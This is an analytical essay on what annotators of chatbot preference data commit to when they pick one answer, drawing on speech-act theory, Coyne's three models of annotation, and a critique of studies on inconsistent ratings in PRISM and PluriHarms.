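In conversation, a person who has no view can say so or keep quiet, which is part of why it is fair to hold her to what she does say. Some compulsory answers also leave room for uncertainty. A criminal jury has to return a verdict, but "not guilty" covers jurors who are unsure as well as those who think the defendant is innocent. An annotator who must choose between A and B has no such option. If she can't decide between them, or thinks both are bad, either choice overstates her view, and she could reasonably say that she chose only because she had to.

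A tie option helps only some of these annotators. "About the same" suits someone who thinks the answers are equally good, but not someone who hasn't understood the story, or who finds A more honest and B kinder and can't weigh the two. A tie also can't show that both answers are bad. A separate rating for each answer could, and some developers collect such ratings. But according to Lambert, almost everyone trains on the comparisons and keeps the ratings as supplementary data.

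A forced click on A is best understood as "A, if I have to pick one". This is still a kind of commitment, because an annotator who thought B was clearly better would mislead the developer by clicking A. But it is weaker than "A is better". The developer strengthens the claim by later recording a reluctant choice as a plain win for A, much as a newspaper would by printing a source's guess without the words "I guess". The developer should therefore answer any objections to the stronger claim.

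### Asking about features and asking about violations

If the wording of a question affects what annotators do when they answer it, it should also affect which labels they give. The clearest evidence comes from *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 3,373 workers recruited online. The researchers collected the labels between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and studied judgments about rules rather than comparisons between answers.

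The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a policy for school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments on a discussion forum. Each code prohibited three features. The apartment code, for example, prohibited dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive in appearance. For each code, the researchers selected 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled each one in each version of the task.

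In the descriptive version, participants said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers then counted a violation whenever a participant had marked any feature. In the normative version, participants read the code and said whether the item violated it, then marked the features that justified their verdict. Since the code prohibited only those three features, the two methods ought to give the same result.

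Participants who only identified features produced more verdicts of violation under all four codes than participants who judged violations. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. That share rose to about 63% among meals whose features people disagreed about a good deal. The participants who judged violations were also less likely to report the features, for 11 of the 12 features in the study.

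Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because these participants knew more about the situation, since a skirt may look short for an office but not for a party. They ran a third version in which people identified features after learning the context, such as whether a dog would suit a small indoor space, and the gap remained. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, nor did having participants mark the features before giving their verdict instead of afterwards.

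The difference also appeared in models. The researchers trained some models on the violations they had worked out from features and others on direct verdicts, then tested both on new items with direct verdicts. The models trained on feature-based labels were less accurate and more likely to report violations where people saw none. On average, the loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

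Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. Wrongly finding a violation could harm a dog's owner, while a mistake about whether the dog is large only misdescribes the dog. In Austin's terms, both groups were giving verdictives, but a finding of violation was closer to a judge's ruling. The suggested explanation is plausible but unproven, since the codes were fictional and nobody could lose a home or a pet.

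Developers face a similar choice with chatbot answers. They can ask annotators which answer is better, or ask whether each answer is honest, specific and kind, and calculate the winner with a formula. The experiment suggests that the two methods may disagree, but it doesn't show in which direction, because someone judging a dog can be lenient by finding no violation, while an annotator comparing two answers can only favor one at the other's expense.

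### Asking for a personal view and asking for a rule

An earlier experiment varied whose standard annotators were supposed to use. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, they are asked to apply one view, which the dataset's creators have set out in guidelines. Two annotators giving their own views can disagree without either having made an error, but when annotators are applying guidelines, a disagreement means that someone has misapplied them or that the guidelines are inadequate.

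Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table shows each group's instructions and how much its members agreed. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement, with 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
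|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators who were asked about "criteria" but given only a short definition agreed as little as those giving their personal views, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with few instructions fall back on their own opinions. A developer who asks which answer is more "helpful", and defines the word in a sentence, may therefore be collecting personal opinions while believing that annotators are applying a company standard. High agreement shows that annotators reached the same verdicts, but not that they thought the guidelines were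 right.

Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of these approaches as descriptive, as they define the term, because all three groups were deciding whether a post was hate speech, not whether its author had broken a platform's policy. The two experiments therefore tested different changes of wording. A developer has to decide both whether annotators should use their own standard or the company's, and whether they should report features or give a verdict.

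Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in written guidelines because other people can read and challenge the view behind the labels. But Lambert says that people outside the laboratory normally never see the instructions given to annotators for commercial chatbots, although OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT before deleting them. He lists as an open question whether annotators follow such instructions or their own values.

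Even if the developer published its rulebook, nobody could later tell which guideline an annotator relied on for a given item, because annotators usually do not record it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out this problem and proposes storing the relevant guidelines alongside each label. For the short story, the record might contain the click on A and a rule about naming specific faults. Readers who doubted the label could then check whether A names such faults, and they would know to take any complaint about the rule to the developer instead of the annotator.

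## Judging by someone else's standard

An annotator who thinks encouragement would do the writer more good may still click A because the developer's guidelines favour naming faults. She has followed the guidelines correctly, and nobody could fairly call her insincere. But if the writer later asks why the chatbot discouraged her, it is not obvious who should defend the claim that A was the better answer, because the annotator doesn't believe it and the developer has never read the story.

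### Speaking from a point of view one does not share

Lawyers are often in a similar position. Mullins, in *Detachment and Deontic Language in Law*, describes a lawyer who tells a client that he has an obligation not to provide an abortion, although she thinks the laws against abortion are wicked. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called statements like hers detached. The speaker adopts the point of view of someone who accepts a set of rules and states what follows from them without endorsing them. Someone who says the same thing while endorsing the rules as a guide to conduct makes a committed statement.

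McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, quotes another of Raz's cases. An Orthodox Jew who knows little about Rabbinical law asks a Catholic friend, who is an expert in it, what he should do. The friend tells him, and both understand that the friend is not giving his own view of what the man really ought to do.

If the Catholic friend gets Rabbinical law wrong, the other man can blame him for bad advice and ask him where the ruling comes from, but the friend doesn't have to defend Judaism. In Marsili's terms, he is both accountable and discursively responsible, but only for a claim about what the law requires. Similarly, the annotator who clicks A against her own inclination is committed only to the claim that A fits the guidelines better.

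Hare described another way to use a value word without endorsing anything. A speaker can use "good" as if it were in inverted commas, to mean roughly "what certain people call good". A literary agent who can't stand thrillers may tell a colleague that a manuscript is a "good" thriller because fans of the genre will praise it. She is reporting other people's evaluations, so she would be wrong if the fans hated the book. A detached speaker applies the rules themselves rather than reporting anybody's attitudes.

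The same sentence can be correct in one of these uses and false in the other. Suppose answer A names faults and answer B is kinder. The written guidelines favour naming faults, but the managers who wrote them usually pick the kinder answer when they compare answers themselves. "A is better" is correct as a detached statement from the guidelines, but false in the inverted-commas use, where "better" means "what the managers call better". An annotator who has read the guidelines and seen the managers' corrections has to decide which she is supposed to follow.

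It also matters how moral the question sounds. According to *Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment*, Hare treated the speaker's endorsement as a test of whether an "ought" is a moral one. On his view, "Morally you ought to tell her the truth, but I'm not in favour of it" is odd in the way that "It's raining, but I don't believe it" is odd. Raz thought that people could make detached moral judgments too, but the paper argues against this. Annotators can avoid this dispute if the question mentions the guidelines, because it isn't odd to say "A fits the guidelines better, but I don't favour it." If the question is only "Which answer is better?", it is harder for them to claim detachment.

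### Showing that a judgment is detached

Detached and committed statements often use the same words. Mullins argues that the difference lies in how people use them. Someone who says what another person must do normally implies that she accepts the rule behind it. The philosopher H. P. Grice called this kind of suggestion, which an utterance carries without literally stating it, a conversational implicature. The speaker can cancel it explicitly ("that's the law, though I think it's a bad one"), or the context may cancel it. In one of Raz's examples, a man at a dinner party tells a vegetarian friend not to eat a dish because it contains meat. The friend knows that the speaker eats meat himself, so he doesn't take the remark as an endorsement of vegetarianism, though a stranger at the table might well do so.

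An annotator who can only press A or B cannot cancel the implicature in words, but the context cancels it for colleagues who know about the guidelines. If the developer later publishes the label in a dataset of "human preferences" without the guidelines, readers are in the stranger's position and will reasonably assume that somebody thought A was better. The developer, not the annotator, has misled them by removing the context that made her judgment a detached one, and it should answer for that impression.

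Detachment also has limits as an excuse, and McBride's analysis of detached statements helps explain why. He puts the "ought" in front of the whole conditional: "You ought to make it the case that, if you intend to follow the guidelines, you choose A." The annotator can comply either by choosing A or by no longer intending to follow the guidelines. McBride rejects the reading "If you intend to follow the guidelines, you ought to choose A" because anyone with that intention could then conclude that she really ought to choose A, however bad the guidelines were.

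McBride's extreme example is a man who intends to be a serial killer. He would be inconsistent if he never killed anyone, but the rule against murder determines how he should resolve the inconsistency. Raz considered a conditional reading but did not adopt it, so this revises his view. It has a sensible result for annotators. Suppose a guideline told them to prefer answers that hide a medicine's side effects. An annotator who applied it could truthfully say that she never endorsed it, but people could still blame her for not refusing the task.

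### Where the guidelines run out

A person can only report what a standard requires if it requires something definite. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) study the latitude annotators have when a standard doesn't. In their example, a user tells a chatbot that he is tired and can't concentrate, and an annotator has to choose a reply using three principles: be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce patients' anxiety. Each principle is reasonable, but the choice depends on how the annotator ranks them. Buyl and colleagues compare the annotator to a judge who has to weigh legal principles against one another.

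The short story could easily raise the same difficulty. If the guidelines list both candour and kindness as merits but don't rank them, an annotator who clicks A can cite candour, but she has to decide for herself that it matters more here. Her judgment is detached insofar as she is applying the guidelines, but she is committed to that ranking, and it would be fair to ask her why she chose it. The annotators in Röttger and colleagues' experiment seem to have relied on their own views in the same way when they had only a short definition to apply.

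Buyl and colleagues examined two public datasets of safety comparisons and concluded that annotators had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Judges also have discretion, but their precedents build up case by case, so other judges can review and correct them. The researchers find no such review built into alignment, even though a trained model can repeat a discretionary choice across millions of conversations.

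### Three reasons to act on a label

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks what reason a developer has to act on a label it disagrees with. He distinguishes three models, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, the developer has no such reason. Annotators apply the developer's own beliefs or preferences to cases it has no time to judge, and the developer can overrule any annotator who gets a case wrong. Under evidence, a label is a reason to believe something, and ignoring it would be irrational, like ignoring a competent witness. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether the story's ending depends on a coincidence, or what a community thinks, such as which remarks writers find insulting.

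If annotators have authority, they give the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not they are likely to be right. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". Choosing A would then be an exercitive, a use of power, rather than a finding. He doubts that a lone annotator could have this power. A group might acquire it if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer consented to follow their decisions. Coyne argues that annotators could have independent authority over the developer even though they answer to it, since governments create independent agencies and sometimes let those agencies supervise them.

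The models call for different procedures. The following table summarises his recommendations, with sample questions adapted to the short story.

| Model | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to check the labels | How to pool them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | "Which answer best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the developer's own labels, or measure agreement among annotators | One winner is usually enough |
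| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know about fiction, is A's criticism correct?" | Measure agreement among annotators | One winner is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most writers want answer A?" | Neither check is suitable | Record the share who chose each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "As a representative of the public, which answer should the chatbot give?" | Neither check is suitable | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

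Developers who check annotators against their own "gold-standard" labels are looking for people who share their judgment. That makes sense under extension, but under authority it would be like a government disqualifying the voters who opposed it. Agreement among annotators is a good sign when they are trying to apply the same standard, but if they are supposed to represent a divided public, very high agreement may only show that the developer recruited people who are too alike.

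Disagreement among annotators also means different things under different models, which affects how their labels should be pooled. Suppose three annotators in five choose A. Under extension, the other two have probably misread what the developer wants, so the developer can record A as the winner and treat the other two labels as noise. If the annotators are giving evidence about a fact, an eighteenth-century argument from Condorcet supports going with the majority. When each annotator is right 60% of the time and they judge independently, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of eleven about 75%. But if the developer wants to know what writers in general would like, the three-to-two split is the relevant information, and recording only a win for A discards it.

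### OpenAI's and Anthropic's annotators in 2022

Developers rarely state which model they are using. The clearest exception Coyne discusses is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, which describes a process that fits extension. The researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to those of OpenAI. They wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. When they recruited annotators, they compared the candidates' rankings with their own and "soft" rejected people who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

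Anthropic's researchers did nearly the opposite in a paper from the same year. They said they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let workers "interpret these concepts as they see fit". They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues and did not filter them by agreement, although they banned a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve as well as a smaller, more thoroughly checked set of labels. Coyne classes this as an evidence model.

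Both papers are four years old, and neither establishes how the two companies instruct annotators today, but they show that the same click could mean different things. Someone who chose A for OpenAI in 2022 was trying to judge as its researchers would, so her judgment could be detached. An Anthropic annotator who made the same choice was applying her own idea of helpfulness, with no company definition to defer to.

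Authority is less common. The best-known example is jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022. It models each annotator in a dataset separately, and the system's user chooses which groups determine its verdicts and in what proportion. Coyne says its designers justify it by who the annotators are, since no classifier can please every user and somebody has to choose. But a developer could pick a jury that agrees with it, which would weaken the jury's claim to represent anyone else.

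### Mixing the models

Some combinations of these models make no sense. Coyne argues that authority and extension are inconsistent. Annotators' authority came from their independence, and a developer removes that independence when it selects annotators for agreeing with it, trains them on its own worked examples and overrules them when they deviate.

Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, because annotators would be aiming at two targets, such as what the developer considers harmful and what really is harmful. The exception is when the developer itself wants labels that track something else. If it wants whatever advice an experienced magazine editor would give, its annotators serve it best by considering what such an editor would say rather than what the developer would say. Evidence and authority are the easiest to combine. The philosopher David Estlund gives the example of a jury.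 People have reason to accept its verdict both because it tends to be right and because the jurors are randomly selected citizens. Even here, a representative may feel torn between seeking the truth and speaking for the people she represents.

Coyne describes three ways real procedures go wrong, one of which is self-defeat, where one part of a procedure undermines another. For example, Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with workers in a Slack channel, which mixed the researchers' own views into the independent judgments they were collecting, though Coyne grants that this may have been a practical necessity. OpenAI's chat room didn't have this problem, because its researchers wanted annotators to adopt their views.

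In fragmentation, vague instructions leave annotators to guess what their role is. OpenAI told its annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't make clear whose idea of harm to use. One person might apply company policy, another the standards of her community and another her own conscience. The developer would then pool claims about different things as if they answered one question. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. The last failure is misattribution, in which the developer's public account of its procedure is inconsistent or doesn't match what it did.

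### Who must answer for the choice of A

Coyne writes about the reasons that labels give developers. He doesn't ask what an annotator commits herself to by clicking. A reader could infer an answer from his models, but he doesn't argue for one.

Under extension, an annotator who clicks A commits herself to the claim that the developer would choose A. If she misreads the story or ignores the guidelines, she owes the developer an explanation. She doesn't have to defend to the writer the claim that A is good advice, because she never made it. The developer has to defend that claim, much as a company answers for what its spokesperson says on its instructions. An annotator also has an excuse if she relied in good faith on a factual error in the guidelines, perhaps about what magazines accept. Marsili gives the example of a person in the Middle Ages who said that the Sun goes round the Earth, as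 the scientists of the day believed.

If the developer wants evidence about a fact, the annotator is committed to the claim itself. She couldn't defend her judgment that A's criticism is correct just by citing the guidelines. She is like a laboratory technician who reports a blood test to a doctor. A careless technician is at fault, but the patient complains to the doctor, who had a duty to use a competent laboratory and to question an implausible result. Likewise, the annotator answers to the developer for her reading of the story, and the developer answers to the writer for relying on it.

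When labels are used as evidence about a community, responsibility depends on what the annotator reports. An annotator who estimates what most writers want is responsible for that estimate. If she gives her own preference as part of a poll, she is responsible only for answering honestly, and the developer is responsible for the claim about writers in general because it selected the sample and added up the results.

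If the annotator has the authority to decide, she is more like a juror. The people she represents could complain that she never read the story, that somebody bribed her, or that no reasonable person could call A helpful. But they couldn't complain merely that she was mistaken, because her job was to settle the question, not discover the answer. The developer would owe the public a fair selection of annotators and would have to follow their decision even if the developer preferred B.

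No single model fits the whole short-story label. Coyne thinks the choice of model should depend on the standard behind each question. Extension suits matters of style, because there is no correct tone and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. Questions of factual accuracy need evidence from people who know the subject, and questions of offensiveness need evidence about a community's standards. He reserves authority for questions such as whether a chatbot should take sides in political controversies. In the short-story case, a careful reader can say whether the ending depends on a coincidence, someone who knows magazine editors can say whether they would mind, and the developer can decide how gently the chatbot should break the news. A single click on A combines all these judgments, so nobody is in a position to defend the whole label.

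Coyne's remedy is to collect separate labels for separate qualities, each by a suitable procedure. This would make it much clearer who should be responsible for what. It would not settle how to weigh candour against kindness when the developer combines the results, and Coyne accepts that this raises the question of extension, evidence or authority again.

### Annotators whom nobody can name

On Marsili's account, anonymity does not cancel whatever commitment an annotator has made, but it may still be wrong to press her about it. Marsili imagines a speaker at a funeral who says that he loved the dead woman dearly. He has made an assertion, but politeness and privacy override the mourners' right to interrupt and ask whether it is true. A close friend could ask him later in private. An annotator has a similar claim to privacy if a disappointed writer comes to her home to question her label,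 but a supervisor could properly question it at work.

The developer is therefore best placed to hold annotators accountable for their labels, provided it can trace each label to the person who made it. If it doesn't keep those records, nobody can ask an annotator for her reasons or let her withdraw a mistaken label. She may still be committed in principle, but the developer has a weak case for passing complaints on to her, because it made challenging her impossible.

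### The charge of responsibility laundering

A developer could take advantage of this distance between annotators and users. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", a term adapted from Rubel, Castro and Pham's "agency laundering". A company launders responsibility when it advertises that independent experts or representatives of the public made the decisions, while keeping much of the control. Some of the blame for harmful outputs then seems to pass to other people. For example, a company might announce that working writers taught its chatbot to criticise fiction, when it had written guidelines that demanded candour and had dismissed the writers who preferred B.

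Buyl and colleagues describe a related danger they call "alignment-washing", in which an alignment process creates a false sense of ethical compliance. They attribute this to leaving annotators too much unexamined discretion. A company can therefore mislead the public by claiming that annotators made decisions it made itself, or that its principles governed choices it left to the annotators.

The developer's best reply is that it can rely on other people's judgment without hiding behind them. Its engineers may know little about fiction. If it asked a fair sample of writers and then overruled them whenever it disagreed, critics could justly call it paternalistic, a risk Coyne himself sees in extension. A developer that sincerely deferred to its annotators can say it had good reason not to interfere, and Coyne accepts that responsibility is then shared to some degree.

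This is a fair defence of leaving a particular label alone, but it doesn't cover the developer's other decisions, including whom to recruit, what to ask, how to pool the answers and whether to release the chatbot. It is also available only to a developer that deferred to someone else's standard, and the best evidence of that is how it treated labels it disliked. If it deleted them, or stopped hiring the people who produced them, it was applying its own standard. OpenAI's 2022 statement that it was aligning a model to its researchers' preferences may sound high-handed, but it made clear who should answer complaints.

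## Whether a settled view stands behind a label

So far the annotator in the example has had a view of the two answers, either her own or one she took from the guidelines. But she may have had none and clicked A because the task required a click. Or she may have formed a view while reading and lost it by the next day. Survey researchers have studied answers like these since the 1960s, and some now argue that they are common in the data used to train language models.

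### Answers that people make up on the spot

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) studied surveys in which the same Americans answered the same political questions several times between 1956 and 1960. Many people changed sides. If they had been changing their minds, more of them should have switched over four years than over two, but answers typically agreed about as well across four years as across two. Converse found that some of the data fit a model in which each person either holds a fixed opinion or picks a side at random every time. In this model, some of the people who answer at random also look consistent, because they happen to pick the same side twice.

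Other answers come from preferences that didn't exist until somebody asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. In a 1971 experiment, he and Sarah Lichtenstein had people choose between two bets and also put a price on each. Many chose the bet with the better chance of winning, then set a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. If they had already ranked the bets, both questions should have produced the same ranking. An annotator might similarly choose response A over B, then give B the higher score when she rates them one at a time.

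People can also have settled views but read the question differently, which psychologists call measurement non-invariance. For example, the political scientist Hakeem Jefferson found in 2024 that the usual scale from liberal to conservative works differently for Black Americans, many of whom call themselves conservative while supporting the Democratic Party. Annotators who label preference data can likewise read "helpful" differently. An annotator who takes it to mean "informative" will favour A, while one who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" will favour B, and each may answer the same way every time. A developer who reads their labels as a clash of values has misunderstood them, because the annotators were answering different questions.

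### Looking for contradictions in existing data

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to preference labels in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they worry more about value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. They also complain that developers have refined their methods for combining labels without first asking whether the labels record preferences.

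To look for contradictions, they needed data in which the same person had rated nearly the same thing more than once. Such data is rare, but they found two suitable datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people to talk with 21 language models. The participants wrote their own messages and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate how harmful the same 150 chatbot requests were, from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top.

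These are ratings, while the click on A is a choice between A and B. An annotator who gives A 80 and B 60 one day, then A 60 and B 40 the next, has lowered both scores by 20 points but still thinks A is better. Unstable ratings are therefore only indirect evidence of unstable choices.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts using a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. They paired items rated by the same annotator if the prompts were similar enough. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the threshold was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's own scores. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

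Some annotators gave very different scores to identical or similar items. One PRISM annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one annotator gave 100 and 0 to two requests that asked, in different technical terms, how to run a nuclear reactor past its safety systems.

### What the counts include

Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the annotator scored two different replies and may have had good reason to score them differently. Ghafouri and colleagues then kept only the pairs in which the same model produced both replies, which left 44. The table shows how they classified these.

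| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as misreading | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a remark about insurrection | 63, 85 |

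The 57% is 25 of 44 cases that the researchers picked because the scores were far apart. It doesn't estimate how many preference labels are non-attitudes, because the table leaves out annotators who scored a repeated item consistently. The 25 cases are less than 4% of all 683 similar pairs.

The researchers classified the cases themselves and report no independent second coder. They asked, among other things, whether the reply was clearly good and whether anybody could plausibly hold a preference about it. They classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes and take this as support for their categories, but the result follows largely from their assumption that people have no real preferences about small talk. The greeting is also a doubtful example of a non-attitude. If the reply was clearly good, as they say, there was something to judge, and the score of 10 was a mistake, perhaps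 a slip of the slider. A score of 50 could mean that the reply was ordinary, and 100 that it had no faults.

Some of the 44 cases may not be repeats over time. After the first exchange of a PRISM conversation, participants saw two replies from the same model side by side. A model can easily produce the same short reply twice, so an annotator might have seen two identical replies and moved the sliders apart because she thought she was expected to give different scores.

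The paper's median inconsistency rate for PRISM annotators, 56%, is hard to interpret because only 20% of the 683 pairs were inconsistent. The median probably comes from a larger pool described in an appendix, which has 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. PRISM conversations opened with up to four replies to a single prompt, so if the larger pool was matched on prompts alone, many of its pairs would be a good reply and a bad reply to the same prompt.

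In PluriHarms, all 673 observations come from seven pairs of requests. Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of their starting requests at eleven levels of harm, so two requests could have similar wording but deliberately differ in harmfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven pairs equivalent and expected a difference in the other four. For example, they thought it worse to ask what personal details a school records about its pupils than to ask how it records grades. On average, the annotators agreed, scoring the requests 51 and 28. But anyone who scored them that way is counted among the 240 inconsistent pairs. The appendix's figures imply that about 106 of the 240 differed in the direction the researchers had expected.

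The three equivalent pairs are better evidence, although a single researcher judged them equivalent. Annotators scored the two requests in a pair within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues also count cases where an annotator rated the worse request as clearly less harmful, which brings the total to 78 strong inconsistencies out of 673, or 11.6%. That figure is more defensible than 36%, but still high enough to worry a developer.

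### Whether steadier annotators are stricter

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the results. For this they used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated the variance of each annotator's scores within a theme. They divided this by the average variance of random sets of the same size, drawn from everything that annotator had rated:

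inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's scores within the theme vary as much as their scores in general. Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, so counting everyone equally makes the verdicts too lenient.

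A ceiling effect could produce much of this link. Suppose a strict annotator scores every request about self-harm between 90 and 100. Her scores vary little within the theme because the scale stops at 100, but her random sets also include harmless requests she scored near 0, so her ratio is low. A lenient annotator who is just as careful might score the same self-harm requests anywhere from 5 to 70 and most other requests near 0, which makes her ratio higher. Dividing by each annotator's own variance doesn't remove this effect, because the ceiling compresses scores in a harmful theme more than in a random set.

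The ratio also makes annotators who draw distinctions look less consistent. The requests within a theme differed in how harmful they were, so an annotator who tells them apart will have more varied scores than one who condemns them all. Ghafouri and colleagues report no test that distinguishes either explanation from real inconsistency.

Their finding that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests also uses the same ratio. They simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each request, with a score of 50 as the cut-off for "harmful". To remove inconsistent annotators, they drew only from the half with lower ratios. According to an appendix, this changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the other half changed it on 11. If the simulation covered all 150 requests, 17 would be 11.3% and the two counts together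 would be 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them.

Some flips were expected, because Li and colleagues had deliberately favoured borderline requests, where one person can change the verdict of a five-person panel. The simulation shows that a verdict can depend on who is on the panel, but it doesn't show that the steadier half is right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

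### Inattention and noise

Some of these annotators may have been tired or careless. PRISM took 70 minutes on average, and the typical PluriHarms participant spent 65 minutes on 150 requests and about 60 questions about her own values and character. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently, and that inconsistency varies with the wording and the type of content, which carelessness alone would not explain. This makes it unlikely that inattention accounts for all of the inconsistency, but someone can pass a check early on and still be tired an hour later. Kirk and colleagues had also warned that a slider would add noise, since placing a reply on a scale takes more thought than picking one of two.

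A statistician might object that none of this requires a new theory, because reward models can include terms for each annotator's reliability and each item's difficulty. Someone who picks A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on that. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right approach, but they argue that similarly inconsistent answers can have different causes, which call for different remedies. A developer should discard an answer from someone with no view, ask a clearer question of someone who is torn, and fix the interface for someone who misread it. They also say that the errors tend towards leniency instead of cancelling out.

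The claim about leniency is weak because of the ceiling effect, but the argument about remedies is good. If an annotator chooses A half the time, we can't tell from the proportion alone whether she was guessing or saw strong reasons on both sides.

### Whether an unstable judgment is still a judgment

Suppose the annotator clicks A today but clicks B next month when shown the same story and answers. This is some evidence that she had no settled attitude. She may still have made a commitment, because commitment as a status doesn't depend on her state of mind. Similarly, a witness who says on Monday that the car was red and on Friday that it was blue has made two claims, and a lawyer may question her about both.

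Conflicting testimony is a fault only because the witness put both claims forward. A coin that lands heads and then tails hasn't contradicted itself. So anyone who criticises an annotator for contradicting herself is already treating her clicks as claims she should stand by.

An annotator who must score every "Hello" can still fairly say that she was guessing, because the task required a score. She could say this even if she had given the greeting 50 every time, so her excuse doesn't depend on her scores being inconsistent.

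A constructed preference can also be a real judgment. An annotator has to read answer A before she can have an opinion of it, just as a juror forms a view during the trial. People's rankings of Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets are troubling because they depended on whether the question asked for a choice or a price, which is irrelevant. The annotator who scored the reply about Kanye West at 87 and 54 is less troubling. She may have noticed its balance on one occasion and its evasiveness on the other. Both are relevant, and she may have judged each of them sensibly. But she seems to have had no view of how much each one mattered, so neither score was a total evaluation in Hausman's sense.

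A genuine evaluation therefore doesn't have to be stable over time. An annotator who learns that the magazine enjoys coincidences has a good reason to switch from A to B. Hare's test lets her reverse a verdict if she can point to a relevant difference. If she can't, she has to give up one of her two verdicts, but she may still have meant each of them when she gave it. It seems fairer to require that her verdict rest on things she would accept as relevant, and that it not depend on the positions of the two answers on the screen.

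Stability isn't sufficient for a settled view either. Some of Converse's respondents had no opinion and gave the same answer twice by chance. Someone who always clicks the longer answer would also be consistent, and so would someone who always applies guidelines that she rejects.

### Asking again and asking why

Developers could learn more by showing annotators some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a separate session. In their worked example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Developers can learn little from a single repeat, because someone choosing at random between A and B will match their earlier choice half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator.

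Converse's model gives a rough estimate of how many annotators were guessing. If a share *g* of them guess at random between two answers and the rest always give the same answer, about *g*/2 will switch when asked again. A switching rate of 10% would then mean that about 20% were guessing. The true share could be lower, since some people switch because they changed their minds or pressed the wrong button.

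Showing the same pair again with A and B swapped would help identify people who favour one side of the screen. An "unsure" button would let people with no view say so, and survey researchers have found that offering a "don't know" option can change results greatly. But neither method would identify an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "kind", because somebody would have to ask her what she meant.

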